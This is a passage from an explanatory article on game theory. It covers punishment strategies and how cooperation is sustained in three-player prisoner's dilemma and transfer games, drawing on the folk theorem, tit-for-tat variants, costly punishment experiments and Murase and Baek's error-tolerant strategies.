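# Program equilibria and punishment strategies in three-player cooperation games

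## Three-player games, equilibrium and the worst that others can do to a player

In a social dilemma, a group does better if everyone cooperates, but each member does better for herself by not cooperating. The best-known case is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Cooperation in such a game usually depends on a threat against anyone who defects, and these threats are harder to design with three players. One line of research tries to build them into computer programs that can inspect one another before playing on their owners' behalf. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs, one per player, in which no player gains by submitting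 a different one.

In its simplest form, a game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. Payoffs measure how much a player likes an outcome, all things considered, so they need not represent money or selfish interests. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change her preferences, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain in the standard textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009). A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that gives each of her actions a probability. She then cares about her expected payoff, which is the average of her payoffs over the outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

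An action is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any of her other actions, whatever the others do. Few games have a dominant action. A more general concept is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, and some equilibria allow large Pareto improvements.

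In one common version of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is dominant because it gives a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs.

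### The three-player prisoner's dilemma

The dilemma can be extended to more players in several ways, which are not equivalent. In some versions the benefit arrives only when enough people contribute, as with votes for a candidate. A player whose contribution would reach the threshold does better to cooperate, so defection is no longer dominant. A simpler version, from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), has no threshold. Each of three players cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 for every cooperator, including herself, plus 2 if she defects.

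| Number of defectors | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | – | 2 | 6 |

If one player switches from cooperating to defecting while the other two keep their actions fixed, she loses 1 because there is one fewer cooperator and gains 2 for defecting. This leaves her 1 better off in every case: she gets 4 instead of 3 if both others cooperate, 3 instead of 2 if one does, and 2 instead of 1 if neither does. Defection is therefore dominant, and in the only equilibrium all three players defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if they all cooperated. Each switch to defection also lowers the other two players' payoffs by 1 each, so the group's total payoff falls by 1.

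This is a public goods game under another name. Each player holds 2 units and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the three players split it equally, so a contribution of 2 becomes 3 and returns 1 to each player. With only two players, if a contribution still returned 1 to each, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each give a player 2, so the players would gain nothing by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the same three-player game with every payoff halved, which makes no strategic difference.

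### How low the others can push a player

A threat can keep a player in line only if carrying it out would leave her worse off than cooperating does. So it matters how bad the others can make things for her if they try. Game theorists call this her minimax value:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \; \max_{a_i} \; u_i(a_i, s_{-i})$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $a_i$ is one of her actions, and $s_{-i}$ lists the mixed strategies of all the other players, who randomise independently. The others first choose strategies that minimise the payoff player $i$ can secure, ignoring their own payoffs. She then chooses her best response, knowing their strategies but not which actions they will draw. Her resulting expected payoff is her minimax value, $v_i$. A set of payoffs is individually rational if it gives each player at least her minimax value, and strictly individually rational if it gives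 each player more.

In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the worst that the other two can do to a player is defect. She then gets 1 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, so her minimax value is 2. Full cooperation gives her 3, so the others can threaten to lower her payoff by 1.

### The transfer game

In the prisoner's dilemma, all players are in the same position and have only one way to hurt anyone. In the transfer game, also from Cooper and colleagues, the player best placed to punish defection is not one of the players tempted to defect.

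Players 2 and 3 each cooperate or defect. Whichever of them cooperates gives 3 to each of the three players, including herself, while one who defects gets 8 for herself and gives the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nothing, play P2, which moves 3 units from player 2 to player 3, or play P3, which moves 3 units from player 3 to player 2. None of these actions affects her own payoff. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

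| Player 1's action | 2 and 3 both cooperate | Only 2 defects | Only 3 defects | 2 and 3 both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 3, 11 | 0, 8, 8 |
| P2 (take from 2) | 6, 3, 9 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 0, 14 | 0, 5, 11 |
| P3 (take from 3) | 6, 9, 3 | 3, 14, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 0, 11, 5 |

Defecting raises player 2's payoff by 5 whatever the others do, because she takes 8 instead of receiving 3. It lowers each of the other two players' payoffs by 3. The same holds for player 3. The gain from defecting is five times as large as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and the question is whether any threat can outweigh it.

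Player 2's payoff is a sum of three pieces, each of which depends on one player's action, so her minimax value can be worked out piece by piece:

- Player 3 contributes 3 to her by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The worst is 0.
- Player 1 contributes 0, +3 or −3. The worst is −3, from P2.
- Player 2 herself chooses between 3 and 8, and takes 8.

Player 2's minimax value is 8 + 0 − 3 = 5. Mixed strategies cannot lower it, since they only average over the same payoff components. She gets 6 under full cooperation, so the other two can deter her from defecting by threatening to hold her to 5, but only if both punish her. If player 3 defects and player 1 does nothing, or if player 1 plays P2 and player 3 keeps cooperating, player 2 gets 8 by defecting, which is 2 more than she gets under full cooperation. By symmetry, player 3's minimax value is also 5. Player 1's is 0, because her payoff depends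 entirely on what the other two contribute.

If player 1 did not intervene, players 2 and 3 would prefer mutual defection to full cooperation, since they get 8 each when both defect and 6 each when both cooperate. In any equilibrium of the single game, players 2 and 3 both defect and share 16 units, while player 1 is indifferent and may do anything. At least one of the pair therefore gets 8 or more, so full cooperation is not a Pareto improvement on any equilibrium, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Players 2 and 3 find it attractive only compared with what each would get as the target of a punishment. This makes the transfer game a harder test of a scheme for sustaining cooperation, because the scheme has to rely on its threats and cannot rely on a shared wish to escape a bad equilibrium.

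### What a third player adds

In a three-player game, punishing one player can also affect the third, a problem that doesn't arise with two players. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who responds to a defection by defecting takes 1 from the defector and 1 from the other player, who may have done nothing wrong. In the transfer game, Player 1 can choose which player to punish, but each punishment rewards the other player, who receives the 3 units she takes.

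To target a punishment, players need to know who deviated from the agreement. In a two-player game, a player who didn't deviate knows that the other one did. But suppose player 1 learns that players 2 and 3 are both set to defect. Player 2 may have broken the agreement, with player 3 defecting to punish her, or it may be the other way round. P2 is the right punishment in the first case, but in the second it gives the deviator a bonus of 3. Cooper and colleagues point out that this problem does not arise in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, where the only punishment falls on everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

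In a two-player game, the minimax value equals the payoff that a player can guarantee herself with a mixed strategy, as John von Neumann proved in 1928. With three or more players, the minimax value can be strictly higher than that guarantee, because punishers who randomise separately can sometimes do less damage than punishers who coordinate their random choices. The minimax value can also be hard to compute. For two players, a computer can find it efficiently by linear programming. For three, Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, by Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, extended the result to coarser approximations. These difficulties don't arise in the two small games above, where the payoffs split into separate parts and the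 worst part from each punisher is easy to identify, but they would make it hard to apply the same method to large games whose payoffs don't split so neatly.

Finally, two of the three players can form a coalition and deviate together. Nash equilibrium does not cover this case, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, two players who defect together get 3 each, the same as under full cooperation, while the third player's payoff drops to 1. In the transfer game, players 2 and 3 raise their combined payoff from 12 to 16 by defecting together. Player 1 cannot reduce that total, so she can make one of them regret defecting only by raising the other's payoff.

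### Repetition and commitment

The traditional remedy is to repeat the game with the same players, so that each can make their action depend on what the others did in earlier rounds. However, the players must not know in advance which round is the last. In a final round of the prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to cooperate, so nobody can use that round to reward or punish behaviour in the one before it. The same argument then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

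A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies yields it. (Whether the players may correlate their random choices can affect which payoffs are feasible, but not in the two games above, because each payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player.) According to the folk theorem, all, or nearly all, feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a proof for players who care about their long-run average payoff. No equilibrium can pay a player less than her minimax value, since she could get at least that much by responding as well as she can in every round. For any feasible payoffs above the minimax values, the players agree on a cycle of outcomes that produces the right averages. If one of them deviates, the others hold her to her minimax value forever, so a temporary gain brings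 her a permanent loss. Similar theorems cover players who discount the future, as long as they are patient enough. Full cooperation can therefore arise in equilibrium in both games, since it pays each player 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the minimax values are 2, and 6 in the transfer game, where they are 0, 5 and 5.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it, because permanent defection by all three players in the prisoner's dilemma also satisfies its conditions. The basic version also assumes that everyone can see who deviated and that the others will punish the deviator even when doing so lowers their own payoffs.

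Players who meet only once cannot punish a defection in a later round, so their original choice has to include the response to it. A player might adopt a conditional strategy such as "cooperate if the others would". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two difficulties with this. First, the conditions can fail to determine what the players do. If each of two players resolves to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their strategies, and if one resolves to match while the other resolves to do the opposite, no outcome is. Second, it is unclear why anyone should believe that a player will carry out an intention she would benefit from dropping.

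Commitment answers the second difficulty by taking the later decision away from the player. She might submit a computer program that reads the other players' programs before it acts. She might delegate to a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan on behalf of every player who delegates to it. Or the players might sign a contract that requires payments between them depending on their actions. Tewolde and colleagues single out contracts as distinctly powerful because side payments change the game's payoffs, while repetition and mediation leave them unchanged. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a binding rule that every defector pays 1 unit to each of the other two players would turn the gain of 1 from defecting into a loss of 1.

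## Punishing a defector by defecting

When the same players meet round after round, the simplest threat they have is to stop cooperating. It needs no program, mediator or contract, only a memory of earlier rounds. Whether it works depends on how much the players care about the future, which game theorists express as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much. (δ can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.) Losing 1 unit in every round from the next one onwards is as bad as losing δ/(1 − δ) units today, which is 1 unit if δ is 1/2 and 9 units if δ is 9/10.

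### Grim trigger

A player who follows grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, and after that she defects forever. Suppose all three players follow it in the three-player prisoner's dilemma. As long as nobody breaks ranks, each gets 3 a round. A player who defects gets 4 once. From the next round on the other two defect, so the best she can do is to keep defecting, for 2 a round. She gains 1 unit immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat deters her if

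$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The threat is also credible, because carrying it out is in each player's own interest. Defecting is dominant in a single round, so once the other two have switched to permanent defection, no player can gain by cooperating.

Punishing a defector by defecting takes both of the other players. If player 1 defects in every round and player 3 keeps cooperating, player 2's defection alone is not enough.

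| Actions in a round | Player 1 (deviator) | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only 1 defects | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 defect | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All three defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Player 1 gets 4 in the first round and 3 in every round after that. She never gets less than the 3 she would have had by cooperating, so this threat fails at every discount factor, however close to 1. Player 3, who did nothing wrong, drops from 2 to 1 in each round of the punishment. Player 2 gains from punishing, since she gets 3 instead of 2, so someone who saw only the actions couldn't tell whether she was punishing player 1 or defecting for her own gain.

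A player can't defect against only one other player, so players 2 and 3 must both defect to reduce player 1's payoff below 3, which leaves all three with 2. The innocent players then do worse than the deviator, who received 4 in one round. Grim trigger is a good deterrent here only because the players expect never to carry out the punishment.

### Tit for tat with two opponents

Tit for tat is more forgiving than grim trigger. In a two-player game, a player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With three players, this rule is incomplete because the other two may have made different moves.

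One way to complete it is to cooperate only if both of the others cooperated in the previous round. This strict version deters a permanent defector exactly as grim trigger does, but it is hardly more forgiving. If player 1 defects once and then cooperates again, players 2 and 3 both defect in the second round to punish her. Each then sees that the other defected, so both defect in the third round and in every round after that. A lenient version, which cooperates if at least one of the others cooperated, is too forgiving. Players 2 and 3 keep cooperating because each sees the other cooperate, so player 1 can defect in every round and get 4 each time.

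Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, recommend a third version, proportional tit for tat, in which a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated last time. With three players the probability is 1, 1/2 or 0. It is easy to work out when this deters defection in the three-player prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player 1 unit in the current round. It also makes each of the other two more likely to cooperate in the next round, by 1/2 each, which is worth 1 unit to her. Those two then respond to each other's cooperation, which is worth a further 1/2 in the round after, then 1/4, and so on. Cooperation pays if

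$$\delta + \frac{\delta^2}{2} + \frac{\delta^3}{4} + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta/2} \ge 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Players need more patience than under grim trigger because the punishment builds up slowly. But if a player defects once and then goes back to the rule, the group eventually returns to full cooperation with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends in full defection. This chance of recovery matters a good deal if players sometimes defect by accident.

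### The transfer game, where the threat is a reward

None of these rules works in the transfer game if players 2 and 3 simply apply them to each other, because both prefer mutual defection to full cooperation. If player 3 answers a defection by defecting, she rewards player 2 and hurts player 1, whose payoff falls from 6 to 0. Player 1's transfer doesn't deter defection by itself either.

| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
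|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 1 plays P2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Both at once | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2's payoff falls below 6 only if player 1 plays P2 and player 3 defects. Suppose the players agree on a version of grim trigger in which players 1 and 3 respond this way in every round after a defection by player 2, and the same rule applies to player 3 with the roles of players 2 and 3 swapped. A defector gets 11 instead of 6 in the round they defect, a gain of 5, and then 5 instead of 6 in each later round, a loss of 1. The agreement holds if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 5, so δ must be at least 5/6. If δ is the chance of another round, the game must last at least six rounds on average, compared with two in the prisoner's dilemma.

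The joint punishment is an equilibrium of the single round, so repeating it forever is also an equilibrium. But the threat is only weakly credible, because Player 1 has no more reason to carry out the punishment than to refuse. She gets nothing in each round the punishment continues, and would get 6 units more per round if everyone agreed to forget the defection.

Player 3 gets 11 a round while player 2 is being punished, compared with 6 under full cooperation, so she has a strong motive to see player 2 blamed for defecting. This may not matter much if everyone sees every action. But suppose player 1 sees only her own payoff. When it drops from 6 to 3, she can infer that exactly one of the other two has defected, but not which one. Player 3 could defect, persuade player 1 that player 2 did it, and collect 11 in that round and every round afterwards.

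### Larger groups

Whether a larger group needs more patience to sustain cooperation by grim trigger depends on how payoffs change as players are added. Suppose that the prisoner's dilemma has *n* players and that each cooperator still adds 1 to everyone's payoff. A lone defector gains 1 immediately, as before, but her payoff falls from *n* to 2 when cooperation collapses. The required discount factor is therefore only 1/(*n* − 1), which is 1/9 in a group of ten. If instead the common pot still grows by half but more people share it, the required discount factor rises with group size but never exceeds 2/3. Economic models of competing firms don't show a consistent pattern either, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*.

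In the version with the growing pot, a single punisher's defection takes only 3/*n* units from the deviator, who gained 2 − 3/*n* by defecting. In a group of 30, 20 of the other 29 players would have to defect permanently for her defection to leave her worse off. If each cooperator instead adds a full unit to everyone's payoff, two punishers are enough in a group of any size. But in a group of ten, their defection takes 2 units a round from the deviator and a total of 14 from the seven players still cooperating.

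Hilbe and colleagues asked how much control a player can have in spite of this. They studied zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered for the two-player prisoner's dilemma in 2012. A player with such a strategy looks only at the last round, and chooses her probabilities of cooperating in such a way that her long-run average payoff and the average payoff of the others obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the others do. An alliance of several players can do this jointly:

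$$\pi_{\text{outsiders}} = s\,\pi_{\text{allies}} + (1-s)\,l$$

Here each π is an average payoff, and the allies choose *s* and *l* within limits that the game sets. Proportional tit for tat has *s* = 1, so a player who uses it always earns the average of the others' payoffs. With *s* = 0, the allies fix the outsiders' average at *l*. If *l* is the payoff from mutual defection and *s* is positive but small, the allies extort the outsiders by keeping most of the group's gains above that level.

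In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player can easily control the average payoff of the other two. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives each of the others 1. The other two's choices don't change their average, because what one of them loses by cooperating, the other gains. Their average is therefore 3 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects, but she can't control how it is divided between them. In the earlier example, player 2 answered player 1's defection with her own, which lowered the others' average to 2, but player 1 got 3 and the bystander got 1. Proportional tit for tat does little better. If player 1 always defects and player 3 always cooperates, player 2 cooperates half the time, and on average player 1 gets 3.5 and player 3 gets 1.5.

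In larger groups, a single player can lose even control of the others' average payoff. For a public goods game in which the pot grows by half, the formulas of Hilbe and colleagues imply that one player can fix that average only in groups of up to six. In a very large group, fixing it takes an alliance of about a fifth of the members, and unlimited extortion takes a third. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one person has to bear a cost so that everyone benefits, even large alliances have little control. In the public goods game, however, an alliance of everybody except one player can always hold that player's payoff at any level between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Two allies in the three-player prisoner's dilemma can therefore keep the third player's average payoff at any level from 2 to 3, no matter what she does, which allows targeted punishment once the two have agreed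 on whom to target. Hilbe and colleagues leave open how such alliances would form.

Players in a large group also have more reason to worry about what the others will do. Suppose a player believes that each of her two opponents follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Cooperating in the first round lowers her payoff in that round by 1, whatever the others do. It leads to lasting cooperation, worth 1 a round more than mutual defection, only if both opponents follow grim trigger, which has probability *p*². So cooperating is worthwhile only if *p*² × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. If *p* is 1/2, the discount factor δ must be at least 4/5, compared with 1/2 if she is certain that both follow grim trigger.

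Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested whether this kind of doubt matters in practice. They had 142 people play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, and chose the payoffs so that the threshold for grim trigger was the same at every group size. One of their games is the three-player prisoner's dilemma described here, with each payoff multiplied by 4 and then increased by 2. In the main version, participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. They could see how many members of their group were cooperating, but not which ones.

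Averaged over the different payoffs, people cooperated 57.2% of the time in pairs and 13.2% of the time in groups of nine, and the rate fell steadily as groups got larger. Groups of three started badly but learned to cooperate, and their cooperation rate was 45 percentage points higher in the last third of the games than in the first. Groups of four or more showed no such improvement and hardly ever reached full cooperation.

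Since the threshold was the same for everyone, the decline can't be due to weaker incentives to stick to an agreement, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute it to uncertainty about the other players. This is plausible, but the theory correctly predicts only the direction of the change. The games were long enough that, even in groups of nine, a player who gave each of the others a 50% chance of following grim trigger should have expected to do better by cooperating. Most players in those groups still defected.

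Biologists met the same difficulty much earlier. In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the evolution of reciprocity in a population whose members play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups, with more successful strategies becoming more common. According to the summary in *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001), natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. This is because the lenient threshold version of tit for tat lets defectors prosper, while the strict version pays off only when everyone else in the group follows it too, which rarely happens while it is uncommon. Even if half the population follows the strict version and groups form at random, the probability that everyone else in a follower's group also follows it is 1/4 with three players and 1/512 with ten.

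Part of this result may come from treating cooperation as all or nothing. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (Takezawa and Price, 2010) lets players vary how much they contribute. In a talk on the same model, Takezawa reported that the results change significantly when players respond in proportion to the group's average contribution instead of using a trigger. The experiment by Martínez-Martínez and Normann gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In a second version, people used a slider to choose any level of cooperation between none and full, and cooperation fell sharply. Few players were willing to raise their contribution first and wait for others to follow. However, an hour-long experiment is weak evidence about which habits would spread over generations.

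Other models have also relaxed the limit on group size without removing it. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (2014) found that conditional cooperation can evolve under a wider range of conditions than earlier work had suggested, but its model still required small groups. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) found that generous strategies do well in small groups, while selfish ones take over in large groups.

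### Paying to punish

If players can't aim defection at one player, they could use a more targeted punishment. Suppose that after each round of the three-player prisoner's dilemma, any player may give up 1 unit of her payoff to take 4 units away from any other player. Player 1 defects and gets 4. Player 2 then punishes her, which leaves her with 0 instead of the 3 she would have had by cooperating. One punisher is now enough, player 3 loses nothing from the punishment, and all three can go back to cooperating in the next round.

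Player 2 ends the round with 1, while player 3, who left the punishing to her, has 2. Player 3 is a second-order free rider, because she cooperates in the main game but lets someone else give up payoff to enforce cooperation. If both reason like this, nobody punishes, and nothing deters player 1 from defecting. The sanction is accurate, but it lowers the punisher's own payoff, so someone has to be willing to accept that loss. Defecting in response to a defection doesn't raise this problem, because it is in the punisher's immediate interest.

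Henrich and Boyd find all the usual answers unsatisfactory. One is to assume that a state or some other institution does the punishing. That may be reasonable for modern societies, but it doesn't explain how people cooperated before they had states, or how they cooperate now in small societies where the state plays little part. Another is to assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing. They almost always lose something, and even a tiny loss brings the problem back. A third is to punish people who fail to punish, then people who fail to punish *them*, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd accept that this is logically sound but call it "a mathematical trick", since it is hard to believe that anyone behaves that way.

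Their own answer relies on conformity. In their model people mostly copy whoever is doing well, but they give some weight, α, to copying what the majority does. Without punishment, conformity can preserve cooperation only if α is above 1/2, and people that conformist would never take up a new practice, however useful. Punishment needs much less support. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers seldom have anyone to punish, so they earn only slightly less than people who shirk the task. Henrich and Boyd show that α then only has to exceed roughly

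$$\frac{e\,\phi}{\rho},$$

where *e* is how often people who mean to cooperate fail to do so by mistake, φ is the cost of punishing someone and ρ is the cost of being punished. If people slip up 5% of the time and a punishment costs its target four times what it costs the punisher, α must be a little over 1%. Adding a stage in which people punish non-punishers lowers the requirement further, because two mistakes have to coincide before anyone needs to act. With enough stages, any amount of conformity will do.

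Conformity can end the regress, but it preserves whatever is already common, which could just as well be a habit of letting defectors off. Henrich and Boyd therefore need competition between groups to explain how punishment spreads. Their argument also requires a population of imitators. Three players who each calculate what is best for themselves have no majority to copy, so the agreement itself has to make punishing worthwhile by rewarding the player who does it.

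In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) observe that people often gang up on free riders. Earlier models assumed that each punisher acts alone and regardless of what others do, which badly hurts punishers when they are rare. If people punish only when enough others are ready to join in, a lone punisher doesn't waste her effort. The transfer game requires the same kind of coordination.

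In experiments, people pay to punish others, sometimes even when they will never meet them again. It is less clear whether punishing benefits the punisher. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others. In half of the sessions, players had a third option of paying 1 unit to take 4 from the other player.

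| Benefit of cooperating | Cooperation without punishment option | Cooperation with punishment option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% |

The option of paying to punish raised cooperation considerably but not average payoffs, because the cost of the punishments cancelled out the gains. People who punished more also earned less. In the sessions where cooperating gave the other player 2 units, the five highest earners never punished at all. The most successful players tended to answer defection with defection, as in tit for tat, while those who paid to punish often set off a round of retaliation. Dreber and colleagues note that most earlier experiments with larger groups had also found no increase in average payoffs, although many of those didn't allow the target to retaliate.

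Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment is a poor way to sustain cooperation when people meet repeatedly. The evidence is fairly convincing for pairs. But the players in those pairs had a free alternative that larger groups lack, since each could respond to a defection by defecting and hurt only the defector.

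## Repeated cooperation when players make mistakes

Grim trigger and tit for tat work well as long as nobody has to carry out the threat. If players sometimes defect by accident, the others will regularly have to punish them, and the group needs a way to return to cooperation. Suppose that in each round a player has a small probability, ε, of doing the opposite of what she intended. Everyone sees what she did, but not what she meant to do.

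A mistaken defection does more damage among three players than between two. In the table below, player 1 defects by mistake in round 1 and everyone otherwise follows tit for tat. In the three-player game, they use the strict version, in which a player cooperates only if both others cooperated in the previous round. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Round | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
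| 1 | D C | D C C |
| 2 | C D | C D D |
| 3 | D C | D D D |
| 4 | C D | D D D |

The two players take turns defecting, so in the two-player prisoner's dilemma described earlier they average 1.5 each and lose half the gain from cooperating. In the three-player game, the players lose all of that gain from round 3 onwards.

The problem starts in round 2, when player 2 sees player 3 defect while player 1 cooperates. She would have seen the same thing if player 3 had defected unprovoked, so a rule based only on the last round can't distinguish a punisher from the player who defected first.

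Under the strict rule, once a mistake has led to full defection, the group returns to full cooperation only if all three players cooperate by accident in the same round. If ε is 1%, cooperation lasts about 34 rounds on average and the defection that follows lasts about a million. Proportional tit for tat does better, because the group recovers from a single mistake with probability 2/3. But an accidental act of cooperation during full defection is just as likely to spread as an accidental defection during full cooperation, so in the long run the group spends about half its time in each state. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that among deterministic rules that react only to the other player's last move, any rate of error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. It finds that deterministic rules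 that also take account of a player's own last move keep the advantage as long as errors are rare.

### Defecting together and starting again

One solution is for players to ignore who defected first. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) simulates the evolution of every rule that depends only on how many people cooperated in the last round, in groups of two to ten. The most successful rule was All-or-None, under which a player cooperates only after a round in which everyone made the same choice. If player 1 defects by mistake, all three players defect in the next round, and since that round was unanimous, they all cooperate in the one after.

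The weakness of this rule is that the punishment is short and player 1 takes part in it. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on purpose gets 4 and then 2, the same total as cooperating twice. If she defects in every round, the others alternate between cooperating and defecting, and she averages 3 while they average 2. Pinheiro and colleagues studied a more generous game, in which a contributor got back 85% of her own contribution, compared with 50% here.

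A longer punishment helps. If players wait for two unanimous rounds before cooperating again, a player who defects once gains 1 unit and then loses δ + δ², so the threat deters anyone whose discount factor is at least about 0.62. A player who defects in every round then averages only 2.67, but still does better than the two players she exploits, who get 2.

### What a safe strategy would have to do

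Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, looked for a strategy that repairs mistakes without letting anyone take advantage of the repair. They studied a public goods game that includes the three-player prisoner's dilemma as a special case, with players who care about their long-run average payoffs. They set three criteria, all of which apply in the limit as mistakes become very rare:

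- **Efficiency.** If all three players use the strategy, they cooperate almost all the time.
- **Defensibility.** A player who uses the strategy never averages less than either of the others, whatever they do and even if they work together.
- **Distinguishability.** If the other two always cooperate, she averages strictly more than they do.

Efficiency and defensibility together make full cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose one player abandons the strategy while the other two keep it. Defensibility means she can't average more than they do. The group can earn at most 9 units a round, so she can average at most 3, which she was already getting.

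The argument depends on the game being symmetric. In the transfer game, no player has a defensible strategy. Players 2 and 3 can defect to hold player 1 to 0 and share 16 units between them, and players 1 and 3 can hold player 2 to 5 while player 3 gets 11.

When strategies spread by imitation, mistakes can help conditional cooperation by revealing how it differs from unconditional cooperation. In a group that never makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators behave just like conditional ones and can become common by chance, which leaves the population open to defectors. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation* (2021) describes a public goods game in which cooperators' mistakes make conditional cooperation evolutionarily stable if the game is likely enough to continue.

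### How much a player has to remember

With a memory of two rounds, a player can face 64 histories, or 40 if she treats the other two players alike. That gives 2⁴⁰ possible strategies, about 1.1 trillion. Murase and Baek checked them all with a supercomputer. They rejected a strategy as indefensible if the other players could lead it into any repeating sequence of moves in which one of them earned more than the strategy's user. About 3.5 million strategies passed, but none was efficient. The best reached full cooperation only about an eighth of the time.

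Two rounds are too few because a defensible player must keep defecting while anyone else does. Once all three are defecting, one player cooperating by mistake changes nothing, since each of the other two still sees somebody defecting. Play leaves mutual defection only if two players cooperate by mistake at once, which happens with probability of order ε². Cooperation prevails only if it is harder to leave than defection, so it must survive any two mistakes.

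A player who defects by mistake twice in a row has to remember a third round to know that she defected first. If she can't, the other two can trick her. They defect first, wait until she defects in self-defence, then cooperate again and act as though she had defected by mistake. She accepts punishment for their defection because she has forgotten who began, and they can repeat the trick forever. Murase and Baek use this to prove that, with *n* players, an efficient and defensible strategy needs a memory of at least *n* rounds.

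For three players, a memory of three rounds is enough. There are about 5 × 10⁸⁶ strategies with a memory that long, far too many to check, so Murase and Baek took the 256 best two-round strategies that also met the distinguishability criterion and changed their moves after histories that two mistakes could have produced. All 256 resulting strategies meet all three criteria.

### Seven rules and one recovery

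They summarise how these strategies work in seven rules, which in plain words are:

1. Cooperate if everyone cooperated in the last round.
2. Make one exception. If you defected alone two rounds ago and the others simply went on cooperating, defect again.
3. If they responded to your defection by defecting, cooperate.
4. If you and another player have just punished someone, and she cooperated while you did so, go back to cooperating.
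5. If everyone was defecting and you and one other player happened to cooperate, cooperate again.
6. If you have been the only defector for two rounds, cooperate.
7. Look back one round further when two mistakes may have occurred. As a rough guide, a player who defected by mistake should cooperate in the next two rounds.

In most other situations the player defects. The next table shows what happens in the three-player prisoner's dilemma if all three players use such a strategy and player 1 makes a mistake.

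| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 2, 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | 1, 3, 3 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3, 3 |

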